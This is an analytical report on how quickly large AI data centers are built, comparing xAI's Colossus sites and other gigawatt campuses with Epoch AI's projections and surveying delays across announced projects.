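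The 122 days cover only construction, not the search for a site. xAI reportedly considered eight locations around the country (Scientific American, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). Musk has said that xAI looked for a vacant factory because it was told a new building could take up to two years. The 122 days also exclude any time xAI spent ordering 100,000 GPUs and waiting for Nvidia to make them, except where that overlapped with construction.

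Permanent power came much later. The cluster started on mobile gas generators, which began to arrive in June 2024. The first grid substation, for 150 MW, opened only in 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* dates the first phase's full operation from then. The first cooling system was also temporary. When xAI began to replace its air-cooled chillers with cooling towers in September 2025, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's usable compute from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e, then restored it in November. The last chillers were disconnected and the third substation was connected by February 2026, almost 22 months after work began and close to the two years that xAI had wanted to avoid.

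The early date is still the relevant one for a forecast of training FLOP, because chips train equally well on temporary power. The later dates matter if a forecast assumes that other companies can build as quickly, since those companies would also need to run for a year or more without the grid.

### Colossus 2, step by step

xAI bought a warehouse of a million square feet in the Whitehaven district of Memphis, along with neighbouring land, for $80 million, according to Baxtel's *xAI*. The table gives the dates of both builds from Epoch AI's records, counted from the first visible work.

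| Site and date | Days since work began | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Colossus** (from April 24, 2024) | | | |
| September 2, 2024 | 131 | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| February 17, 2025 | 299 | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| July 22, 2025 | 454 | 276,000 | 340 MW |
| **Colossus 2** (from February 28, 2025) | | | |
| October 19, 2025 | 233 | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 402 | 556,000 | 490 MW |
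| June 15, 2026 | 472 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| November 30, 2026 | 640 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |

The dates are approximate because most are days on which Epoch AI had an image or a company statement, and the capacity may have arrived some weeks earlier. The June figure is partly inferred. SpaceX had described an expansion of at least 220,000 GPUs, and Epoch AI accepted that it had happened after finding enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW.

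xAI's own figure for the first cluster at Colossus 2 is 91 days, which is hard to reconcile with the 233 days in the table. Epoch AI saw turbines that were not fully connected on September 8, 2025, and connected ones on October 19. If the cluster started between those dates, a 91-day count began in June or July, more than three months after bulldozers arrived. The 91 days probably cover the installation of the computing hardware and little of the preparation for it.

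News reports also overstated progress at the site. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* described 200 MW as already live six months after the purchase, whereas Epoch AI saw 121 chillers in September that could support 200 MW. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* warned that GPUs start running some time after a data center is ready, and added that Nvidia had allocated chips to xAI but xAI still had to raise the money for them.

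### When Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, in line with xAI's plan to build it in 12 months. In January 2026, Musk announced on X that the site was already operating at 1 GW and would grow to 1.5 GW by April, according to Infobae's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026).

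Epoch AI disputed Musk's claim within days, estimating that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power even in winter. It expected the site to reach 1 GW by May (3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*). Epoch's later record puts the site at 239 MW of IT power in the month of Musk's claim, or roughly 335 MW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.4, about a third of Musk's figure.

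SpaceX's prospectus also undercuts the claim. It reports a combined "nameplate compute draw" of 1.0 GW on March 31, 2026, for Colossus and Colossus 2, which are eight miles apart. This measure is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their power draw, whether or not they are running, and it excludes cooling. Subtracting the roughly 340 MW at Colossus leaves about 660 MW for Colossus 2, ten weeks after Musk had announced a gigawatt there. By June 30 the combined figure was 1.4 GW, according to Heffernan, which leaves a little over 1 GW for Colossus 2.

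By Epoch AI's measure, the site had roughly 690 MW of facility power in early April and 1.3 GW in mid-June. It therefore passed 1 GW two to four months later than the November projection and 13 to 15 months after land clearing. Musk promised 1.5 GW for April. If he meant facility power, the site probably reached it in the autumn. If he meant IT power, Epoch AI expects the site to reach it in February 2027.

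Colossus 2 was built very quickly, but it still ran two to four months (17 to 33%) behind its 12-month schedule, even though the project had unusual control over its own power supply. Epoch AI's projection was also too early, but it was more accurate because it was based on what had been built.

Musk's more recent schedules need the same caution. On September 25, 2026, he wrote that Colossus 2 had 550,000 GPUs, that another 220,000 would be fully operational the next week, and that 220,000 more would follow in November, which would bring the total to 990,000. Epoch AI's figure for the end of November corresponds to about 590,000 GPUs at 2.5 H100e each. xAI has been adding buildings nearby, and some of the difference may come from Epoch AI not counting them as part of the site.

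Even at the end of 2026, outsiders couldn't tell how much of the capacity Musk claims around Memphis was operational and how much was installed but had no electricity (Skidmore 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*).

### What made the speed possible

The first cause is that xAI started with existing buildings, a factory for Colossus and a warehouse from 2023 for Colossus 2, so it didn't have to build their foundations, walls and roofs. SpaceX compares its 122 and 91 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center, but that benchmark includes constructing the building.

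The third building at Colossus 2 will show how much xAI's speed depends on starting with existing shells, because xAI is constructing this one from scratch. Its roof was half finished in June 2026, and Epoch AI expects the building to be complete in February 2027. It is probably the $659 million building for which xAI sought a permit in March 2026. If so, and it opens on schedule, xAI will have put up a new building in about a year, and existing shells will explain less of the company's speed than they seem to.

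Power was the larger obstacle. Utilities told xAI that a grid connection for its first cluster would take years, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, which puts the wait at five years or more in Virginia and other parts of the eastern United States. So xAI brought its own generators. For Colossus 2, it bought a former Duke Energy power plant site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, installed gas turbines there and ran power lines to the data center. The site had 27 turbines in January 2026, 46 in May and 69 by July, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 MW.

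Placing the turbines in Mississippi let xAI add generation as fast as it could rent or buy the machines, because regulators there allowed portable turbines to run for up to a year without an air permit. Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026, when its owner told a court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company for the region, did not connect the site to its grid until the end of November. Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt, but TVA did not confirm that figure.

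Having a single decision-maker probably helped too. Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX and controls more than half of its votes. In its prospectus, SpaceX credits its speed to doing most of the work itself and to the culture he created. That explanation is partly promotional, and we can't know how fast xAI would have built with an ordinary board. But some of its choices would have been hard to get approved at a more cautious company. It starts construction before it has settled how to power a site, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД*, and it has run turbines despite lawsuits.

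xAI also postponed work that the chips did not need. It promised Memphis a recycled-water plant to supply the data centers, then stopped with the plant partly built. City officials had no binding agreement to enforce, and the company now says work could restart in early 2027.

### Permits, lawsuits and the vote on a moratorium

In early 2025, xAI applied to install 15 permanent turbines at Colossus in Memphis. Months later, the Southern Environmental Law Center flew over the site and found 35 turbines operating. After the group threatened to sue, the county health department approved the 15 permanent turbines, and the temporary ones were removed at about the time similar turbines appeared in Mississippi.

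In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and environmental groups sued over xAI's turbines in Southaven, arguing that dozens of portable turbines in one place amount to a power plant and need a Clean Air Act permit. The federal government sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case, citing national security. A federal judge in Mississippi rejected that request on October 20, according to CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium*.

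State regulators have been more accommodating. In March they approved 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of about 1.2 GW, and in November they upheld that permit on appeal. A July agreement allows the temporary turbines to be removed in stages as the permanent ones start up, with the newest staying until July 2027. Regulators have also accused an xAI affiliate of starting earthworks at three sites before the required stormwater permit covered them, with possible fines totaling about $6.1 million (ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*). That is less than Anthropic's daily rent at the two sites, so fines of this size are unlikely to slow construction.

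On the day of the court's decision, a moratorium on new data centers failed in the Memphis City Council on a 6–6 tie. Mother Jones' *Memphis wants to be the “Digital Delta.” Its residents want to breathe* (2026) gives its length as 18 months, while CBS News gives a year. The council instead passed a 135-day pause, which runs to early March 2027. Some members complained that they had no time to read it. Accounts differ on whether the pause stops construction or only new applications. Even the longer moratorium would have left existing data centers running, and neither measure applies to the buildings that xAI is adding in Mississippi.

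None of this visibly slowed Colossus 2 as it grew from 239 MW to 1,246 MW of IT power, but the effect could come later. Analysts cited by ServerNews count 89 turbines at the site, able to generate about 2.5 GW, but expect environmental rules to limit xAI to 1.24 GW of its own generation. Even with 1.2 GW from the grid, they expect a shortfall of about 300 MW, which batteries or more outside power would have to cover. A ruling for the NAACP could also stop other developers from relying on portable turbines, which the organisation says is part of its purpose.

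### Whether other projects can build as fast

Among the campuses Epoch AI tracked in November 2025, the projected time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. No site had reached a gigawatt yet. Colossus 2 had the shortest time, at 12 months, but its figure has since risen to between 13 and 15 months. It would still be among the fastest if the other sites were also delayed.

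The build times also start from different stages of construction. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction, which at a new campus means the time includes putting up the main buildings. At Colossus 2 the warehouse was already standing, so part of the gap between one year and 3.6 years is work that someone else had done in 2023.

This spread makes a big difference for 2030. A campus that breaks ground in January 2028 would reach a gigawatt in spring 2029 if it took 1.3 years, early enough to train a model for 2030, but not until summer 2031 if it took 3.6 years. A forecaster who treats Colossus 2 as typical will count many late-starting campuses that won't be ready in time.

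Colossus 2 is a poor guide to how quickly a typical campus can be built, because it is well known for being fast. The fastest project in any group attracts the most attention, and its speed comes partly from skill and partly from favourable conditions. Colossus 2 had a large empty warehouse a few miles from a retired power plant, in a state that let portable turbines run without a permit. Few sites offer all of that. Turbines are also scarce. xAI's orders take up about two-thirds of the order book of Solaris, its main rental supplier, so other developers can't all follow the same route at once.

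Another problem is that the 122-day record was for only 139 MW of IT power, a tenth of what Shackelford alone is meant to have. But Colossus 2 shows that xAI can build faster at larger scale. About 15 months after work began at each site, Colossus had 340 MW and Colossus 2 had 946 MW. Colossus 2 added about 3 MW of IT power a day between October 2025 and June 2026, compared with an average of 2 MW a day since land clearing.

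Even that pace is slow for the largest planned campuses. A 5 GW campus with 3.85 GW of IT power would take about three and a half years to build at 3 MW a day and more than five years at 2 MW. If work started at the end of 2026, the campus would be finished in mid-2030 at the faster pace, too late for a long training run that year. Developers can work on more buildings at once, and a few will probably beat these rates. But they would have to build faster than the fastest builder so far for several years, probably without an existing warehouse to start from.

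Cleanview credits xAI with inspiring many other companies to generate their own power, which would shorten the wait for electricity, the longest wait most projects face. If the practice spreads, build times across the industry could move toward xAI's, although permits and the supply of turbines would limit how quickly that happens.

Musk has said he is fully confident that xAI will bring 10 GW of computing capacity into use in 2027. Analysts cited by ServerNews think this is possible if everything goes well, partly because xAI built its first two sites so quickly. Colossus 2 added about 1 GW of IT power between January and November 2026, so the target is ten times that in about the same time. SpaceX has borrowed $40 billion to buy chips, which would pay for about 1.3 GW at Epoch AI's typical hardware cost of $30 billion per gigawatt.

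## Projected and actual dates at other gigawatt sites

Colossus 2 was one of five sites that Epoch AI expected to reach 1 GW of facility power in 2026. On November 4, 2025, when the largest of the five had less than half that power, Epoch AI projected the month each site would reach 1 GW. Most of these projections can now be compared with what the companies built.

Epoch AI has since switched from reporting facility power to reporting IT power, so the comparison needs a conversion. For New Carlisle, the figures below multiply IT power by 1.2, Epoch AI's default ratio of facility power to IT power for hyperscalers. For Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia) and Meta's Prometheus, they use a range of 1.2 to 1.4, because other companies own some or all of the buildings that Microsoft and Meta use there. For Abilene, Epoch AI estimates 147 MW of facility power per building.

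| Site and milestone | Projected in November 2025 | Latest record | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, 1 GW | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta, 1 GW (borderline) | March 2026 | not reached; 0.76 to 0.89 GW since June 2026 | no date |
| Prometheus, 1 GW | May 2026 | not reached; expected between January and July 2027 | 8 to 14 months |
| Abilene, 1 GW | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimated) | 4 months |
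| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | March 2026 | April 2026 | 1 month |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, full operation | September 2027 | May 2028 (projected) | 8 months |
| Hyperion, first phase | January 2028 | January 2028 (projected) | none so far |

None of the five sites reached 1 GW by its projected month. Colossus 2, which the table leaves out, was two to four months late. If all five had kept to their dates, they would have had at least 5 GW in total at the end of July 2026. According to Epoch AI's current records, they had 4.2 to 4.4 GW. The shortfall in power was much smaller than the number of missed dates suggests, because the three sites still below 1 GW were partly open and the other two had grown past it.

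The delays were small relative to total construction time but large relative to the time remaining when the projections were made. Abilene took 29 months from land clearing to reach 1 GW, about 15% longer than projected. But in November 2025 it was projected to need about eight more months, and it took twelve. New Carlisle was projected to need about two and a half more months and took four and a half. Time remaining is the fairer comparison for a projection made late in a build, because the earlier months had already passed.

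Measured in IT power, the delays would look much worse. New Carlisle passed 1 GW of IT power only in October 2026, Prometheus should reach it in July 2028, and Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta will never reach it with their present buildings. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, a newsletter's survey of the largest campuses, mistakenly described Epoch AI's milestone as a gigawatt of IT power, while GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) correctly gave it as total power. The newsletter also noted that SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle fourth, whereas Epoch AI expected it to be the first to a gigawatt. It was first according to Epoch AI, which made both the forecast and the records used to check it.

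### Abilene, building by building

Of the four sites, the evidence is best for Abilene, because Oracle and the developer Crusoe have both made statements about it. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing there to the end of May 2024.

| Buildings | Operational from | Total IT power | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 26, 2025 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement that the first phase was live, and a satellite image |
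| 2 | December 24, 2025 | 206 MW | completion date in a Texas building filing |
| 3 and 4 | May 23, 2026 | 412 MW | one month after Oracle wrote that 200 MW was running |
| 5 and 6 | September 10, 2026 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| 7 and 8 | November 1, 2026 | 824 MW | comparison with the progress of building 3 |

The overhead image of the third and fourth buildings was misleading. On March 24, 2026, both looked complete, though fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. In its April 17 report on the Stargate sites, Epoch AI counted four buildings as operational, with 0.6 GW of facility power, and projected that the campus would be finished in the third quarter. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which matched only two buildings.

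Epoch AI then halved its estimate of current capacity because, according to its *Changelog*, it had moved the date for four buildings from April 1 to late May. The April report's summary on *Elliot Stewart*, the Epoch AI profile page of one of the report's two writers, now gives 0.3 GW. Epoch AI also reassessed buildings 7 and 8 and moved their date from July to November. The projected finish therefore stayed in July from November 2025 until mid-April 2026, slipped four months in one revision, and hasn't moved since.

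In the autumn, Epoch AI's database instead underestimated Abilene's power. Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk told investors on September 10 that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings. According to the changelog, Epoch AI did not raise the site's current power from 421 to 618 MW until October 28, so the database was missing about a quarter of the site for about seven weeks.

Abilene reaches 1 GW only when its last two buildings open, because the other six have only about 0.88 GW of facility power. The opening date for those two buildings is also the least well supported in the record. Epoch AI judged that building 8 in March 2026 looked roughly as building 3 had in September 2025, and added seven months because it assumed building 3 had opened in April. Epoch AI now dates building 3's opening to late May, eight months after the September image, so the same reasoning would put building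 8's opening in the second half of November. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings on its September call, and the newest satellite image in the record is from July. The delay at Abilene is probably four to five months, but no public statement confirms that the last two buildings have opened.

Part of the gigawatt that OpenAI gave up may still be built for Microsoft, which has since agreed with Crusoe to use the adjacent 900 MW site. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that this site would have 1.5 million H100e by November 2027.

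### New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta

Epoch AI puts the start of land clearing at New Carlisle in February 2024. Seven buildings were operating by June 2025, another four by late December, and five more by March 23, 2026. The last five raised IT power from 626 to 910 MW, and facility power from about 0.75 to 1.09 GW. Any plausible ratio of facility power to IT power gives the same date for crossing 1 GW.

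According to Amazon's account in DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025), construction began in September 2024, seven buildings were running within seven months, and the campus became "fully operational" in October 2025. By Epoch AI's count, the same seven buildings took more than 16 months from the first land clearing. They had about a fifth of the IT power planned for the site, so a forecaster who took "fully operational" to mean the whole 2.2 GW campus would have overcounted about fivefold.

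The March date is also an inference. In February, several backup generators at the five buildings still looked incomplete, and Epoch AI estimated the opening date from how long earlier buildings had taken to open after reaching a similar state. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the next two buildings to open on June 21, but its database now gives October 19.

Fairwater Atlanta also fell short of a gigawatt. The developer QTS first presented the project in August 2022, on 615 acres it had bought for $154 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the start of land clearing to April 2023, the start of operations at the first two buildings to October 14, 2025, and at the other two to June 14, 2026. Microsoft announced the opening on November 12, 2025,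 according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI ‘super factory’ online* (2025), so Epoch AI's date is, unusually, about a month earlier than the company's.

The March 2026 projection presumably assumed that all four buildings would be open. If so, construction was about three months late. Building 4 had its roof and all its mechanical equipment in February but was probably still being commissioned in mid-May. Even the finished site has only 636 MW of IT power, so reaching 1 GW of facility power would require a ratio of facility power to IT power of nearly 1.6, well above Epoch AI's defaults. The projection was therefore wrong mostly because it overestimated the size of the site. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

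### Prometheus and the wait for gas turbines

Prometheus has slipped the most, for mixed reasons. Meta spread the campus across a business park in New Albany, Ohio, in weatherproof tents, rented buildings and ordinary data centers, and outsiders have had trouble deciding which of them belong to it. In January 2026 GlobeSt, citing Epoch AI, traced the campus to a conventional data center begun in 2017. In April Epoch AI removed five older Meta data centers and one tent from its estimate, after an industry expert familiar with the project said they were not part of the AI cluster. The change cut the projected compute from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100e. Epoch AI's record of the campus now begins with land clearing in 2022.

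This correction doesn't explain the whole delay. The buildings that Epoch AI removed accounted for about 200,000 H100e, which would have needed about 280 MW at the power per chip of Colossus's H100s. Epoch AI now puts Prometheus at 368 MW of IT power in May 2026. Adding the 280 MW gives about 650 MW, or at most 0.9 GW of facility power, which is still short of the projected gigawatt.

Most of the remaining delay comes from electricity. By August 2026 the 12 northern tents looked complete, but each group of six was waiting for its own gas power plant. Drone video on August 19 showed no turbines running at the first group's plant, and in September a full set of turbines stood there idle. The second group's plant is due to be finished in the third quarter of 2028, according to its developer. Epoch AI expects those tents to be running in July 2028, which it calls a conservative estimate. If that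 date is right, the six tents, which have room for about 154 MW of IT power, will have stood empty for almost two years. The gap between finished buildings and usable compute is much wider here than at Abilene, and satellite images of the roofs alone would not have shown it.

Epoch AI repeatedly pushed back its projections for Prometheus. In June 2026, it expected the site to have 1.0 million H100e by October. Its September study of power records projected 716 MW of IT power in October and 854 MW in January 2027. The October edition lowered the January figure to 740 MW and moved the millionth H100e to about July 2027, nine months later than the June edition projected. It also projected that the site would reach 1 GW three to six months later than the September study had.

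Epoch AI also revised figures for dates that had already passed. The September edition gave Prometheus 493 MW in May 2026, a third more than the current 368 MW. The January 2026 figure rose from 339 to 368 MW. The June study of computing capacity gave Prometheus the record in late May, with 760,000 H100e. Epoch AI now estimates that Prometheus had 419,000 at that time, which makes New Carlisle, with 686,000, the largest site. This lowers the last point of the June trend by about 10%, too little to change the growth rate much. However, it means that even the "observed" half of a growth curve contains estimates that may fall later.

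### Fairwater Wisconsin and Hyperion

Epoch AI expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in March 2026. It now dates the first building to April 16, based on a post by Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, indicated that month that the campus was going live ahead of schedule, but Baxtel, a data center directory, notes that it was unclear then whether the site was fully operational. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said that it was. Another directory, Data Center Map, dates the opening to June 2026 in its entry *Microsoft Fairwater 1 Campus*. The first phase therefore opened one month later than Epoch AI had projected by its own revised date, or three months later by Data Center Map's.

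The projected date for the full campus has moved from September 2027 to May 2028. This eight-month change reflects both a delay and a change of plan, because most of the campus's planned power is in the nine buildings of the new design. Microsoft had already paused construction of the second phase in January 2025. Baxtel's *Hyperscale Data Center*, an entry for one 241-acre parcel in Mount Pleasant, records the same pause, for a design review, and a restart in November 2025.

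The grid operator MISO was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which acknowledges that this doesn't quite fit its own lower estimate. Building 2 is due only in February 2027, so the campus should end 2026 with 369 MW of IT power, or 440 to 520 MW for the whole facility, about a third of MISO's figure. A load forecast for a given year is therefore a poor substitute for a construction record, even at a site that the owner is actively building.

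Hyperion's first phase is still due in January 2028, but Meta set that date itself, so the fact that it hasn't changed is weak evidence that the project is on schedule. Epoch AI expects the new power stations for the site's 1.8 GW load to enter service in December 2026, more than a year before the buildings should need them. This is the reverse of the order at Prometheus, and it makes a delay for lack of power less likely.

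### Revisions to the size of sites

Epoch AI also changes its estimates of how large the sites will be, and these changes go in both directions.

| Site | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, projected compute | 3.7 million H100e (June 2026) | 4.1 million (September 2026) |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, projected compute | 5 million H100e (November 2025) | 4.5 million (July 2026) |
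| Prometheus, projected compute | 1.0 million H100e (April 2026) | 1.16 million (October 2026) |
| Fairwater Atlanta, compute with four buildings | 740,000 H100e (June 2026) | 769,000 (July 2026) |
| Abilene, projected IT power | 843 MW (September 2026) | 824 MW (October 2026) |

Apart from large cuts such as the one at QTS Cedar Rapids, these changes are mostly under 20%. Projected compute and power can also change in opposite directions. In September 2026 Epoch AI lowered Hyperion's projected IT power from 1,676 to 1,632 MW, but its compute estimate was higher than in June, so it evidently expects more efficient chips there. In November it raised projected power slightly at Huawei's Horinger site in China and cut projected compute by 16%. For Colossus 2, the November 2025 projection of 1.4 million H100e during 2026 was close to the 1.48 million on record at the end of November 2026, even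 though the site reached a gigawatt later than projected.

Since 2026 Epoch AI has published an automatic log of such changes, which separates "revisions" from "buildout progress". The log covers power, compute, cost and chip counts but not changes to dates, so measuring slippage requires comparing old editions with new ones.

The log records new capacity at New Carlisle on October 19, at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site on October 31, and at Abilene on November 1. In September, Epoch AI had projected exactly these dates for the same steps, so the capacity probably became "current" only because the projected dates had arrived, as may have happened at Prometheus. If so, the log's dates can't be used to check whether the three steps happened on time.

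Dates for smaller steps showed no consistent shift between the June and September editions. The first part of Goodnight, a Google site in Texas, moved from June to December 2026, and an expansion at Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, moved from May to August. An expansion at Google's New Albany site apparently moved earlier, from December to August. More than a dozen other dates did not change, which may mean only that Epoch AI had not looked at those sites again. One of the largest shifts came after the September edition, when Epoch AI moved the first capacity at Shackelford to August 2027 from the June edition's date of January 2027, probably because it now allows for the installation of chips.

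Epoch AI's dates have margins of error of three to six months, so errors in dating the opening could partly explain a slip of two months at New Carlisle or four at Abilene. Chance is less likely to explain why all five gigawatt dates slipped.

All of the sites in the first table were under construction in November 2025, and New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta, Prometheus and Abilene each had at least one building running. Their owners had land, money, a user and some power. Projects that lack these can fail in ways that half-built campuses rarely do. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, the planning commission put off a decision on a proposed Amazon data center because of unanswered questions, according to GlobeSt. GlobeSt also describes "phantom data centers", whose developers have asked for electricity without firm plans to build. The delays of two to four months at New Carlisle, Abilene and Colossus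 2 are therefore best read as a lower bound for campuses that are still only planned.

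## Delays and cancellations across all announced projects

Most of the capacity announced for 2029 and 2030 belongs to campuses that nobody has started to build. Several firms have tracked long lists of announced projects, and most report that between a quarter and a half of the projects or capacity is late or likely to be late. But they define lateness differently, and some count projects while others count gigawatts.

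### The Sightline survey

*Data center outlook* (Wang 2026), published in February 2026 by the energy data firm Sightline Climate, is the survey that journalists quote most often. It covers 777 data centers larger than 50 MW, announced worldwide since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. At least 16 GW of this, in about 140 projects, was due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although a data center of this size usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. Wang expected that 30 to 50% of the 16 GW would not open by the end of the year.

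The estimate drew on the record for 2025. Of 110 projects due that year, 26% were late, and the owners of another 10% quietly revised their dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). "Late" seems to mean that a project did not open in its planned calendar year, since Latitude Media (2026) describes the timelines as spilling over into 2026. By that definition, a project that slipped from January to November 2025 would not count as late.

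It is also unclear whether the 26% is a share of capacity or of projects. Wang and a press release from Sightline Climate (2026) apply it to capacity, while news reports apply it to the number of projects. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 GW came online in 2025. If the 26% refers to capacity, about 8 GW was due that year. Even if half of the 16 GW due in 2026 were late, the remaining 8 GW would exceed the amount that opened in 2025.

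Sightline's forecast is hard to reconcile with its count of capacity under construction. For 50 to 70% of the 16 GW to open by December, developers would have had to finish 3 to 6 GW that showed no sign of construction in February. Either Sightline expected some developers to build unusually fast, or more capacity was under construction than it had found.

Sightline's data are also weakest for the campuses that matter most for training, because Amazon, Meta, Vantage and the Stargate partners don't publish project timelines. The developer QTS does, so Sightline could see that about a quarter of QTS's pipeline of nearly 5 GW was still under construction after the promised date. Sightline found that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies. It had recorded only nine cancellations, a little over 1% of its list.

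Later reports made the February survey look better confirmed than it was. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) describes a July 2026 outlook from the firm Currence with the same 777 projects, 190 GW and 30 to 50% range, almost certainly because the outlook reuses the survey.

CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) relays that 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027 was under construction in April 2026. This is a weak sign of delay, because a site due in late 2027 could start construction in the second half of 2026 and still open on time. ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026) reports stronger evidence from the investment bank Jefferies, which found in June that builders had started only half of the American capacity due in 2026. With six months left, the other half was very unlikely to open on schedule.

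### Satellite images and project databases

The satellite-imagery firm SynMax found signs that about 40% of American AI data centre sites due in 2026 would miss their dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. SynMax looked for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then compared them with company statements, permits and interviews.

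SynMax's sample included campuses for frontier labs. At Shackelford, images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of building on only one. SynMax thought the first building might open by the end of 2026 but considered 2027 more realistic. It also saw only one building under way at OpenAI's site in Milam County. OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy replied that their projects were on schedule. Epoch AI now expects the first building at Shackelford to start operating in August 2027, so SynMax was probably right about that site.

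Analysts at GlobalData, a market research company, report in MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) that 526 of the 583 projects announced worldwide in 2025, or 90%, had not reached construction by June 2026. They rated 31 of the 526 as highly likely to go ahead, 387 as moderately likely and 108 as unlikely.

The 90% is not a rate of delay. GlobalData says an AI data center takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build, so most projects announced in 2025 should still have been in planning. The 387 projects from 2024 and 149 from 2023 that had also not started are more worrying. All these figures are numbers of projects, so a 20 MW building counts as much as Hyperion.

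A white paper from Oxford University's Smith School and the financial services company Marex found that 35 to 50% of planned AI data centers were behind schedule. The announcement, Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), doesn't describe the sample or state how many months late a project must be to count as behind. Stephen Lezak, one of the paper's writers, described a significant share of announced capacity as "bragawatts". The paper's main concern was that copper and transformer prices already reflected the announced schedule, which could lead to oversupply when projects arrived years late.

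Rystad Energy, a research company, expects the United States to add 121 GW of the 300 GW of data center facility power announced for 2027–2030 (*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline*, 2026). It weights each project by its operator, customer and power supply, and gives speculative projects little or no weight. It expects 49 GW of the 191 GW planned for 2029–2030 (26%), which implies 72 GW of the 109 GW planned for 2027–2028 (66%). About half of the capacity planned for 2027–2028 is already under construction.

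### SemiAnalysis's reply

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis, which sells its own forecast of data center capacity, disputed the claim that half of the American capacity due that year was late or cancelled. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) reported that the firm's forecast for the end of 2026 had changed in six months by only about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for colocation, which is space leased from outside developers.

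They first objected to Sightline's sample. According to their satellite data, the two largest hyperscalers had more than 5 GW under construction at their own sites, excluding sites built by outside developers. They concluded that Sightline probably tracks large, publicly announced projects, a sample that overrepresents newcomers with speculative plans.

They also argued that most of the supposedly late capacity never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. APR Energy announced a 400 MW Texas campus in June 2025, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and customers. Cloudburst, another newcomer, planned only 50 MW of its 1.2 GW Texas site for 2026, but some estimates count all 1.2 GW as due that year. SemiAnalysis places early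 projects like these in 2028 or later, so its forecast doesn't change when they miss 2026.

Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past the riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. Such a project can still be late. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius a first 50 MW in four months and took ten or eleven. Core Scientific fell behind on delivering 250 MW across several locations to the cloud company CoreWeave after problems with permits, weather and a redesign for newer Nvidia chips.

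Their largest example is Project Jupiter, the 2.2 GW Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, which the developer STACK is building for Oracle and OpenAI. It was to run on two groups of gas turbines, each just under the pollution threshold for a stricter permit. State regulators doubted that the turbines would stay under it and postponed their decision. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which still needed gas from a new pipeline. The state land office had already refused the pipeline's route, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis then moved its forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029.

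In June, Oracle promised delivery in the first half of 2027. By October, according to The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026), it had issued a force majeure notice, which protects a company when events outside its control prevent it from meeting a contract. In November, Epoch AI's records still listed a 2028 completion date for the site. If SemiAnalysis is right, nearly a quarter of the power planned for the seven Stargate sites will arrive at least a year later than Epoch AI projects.

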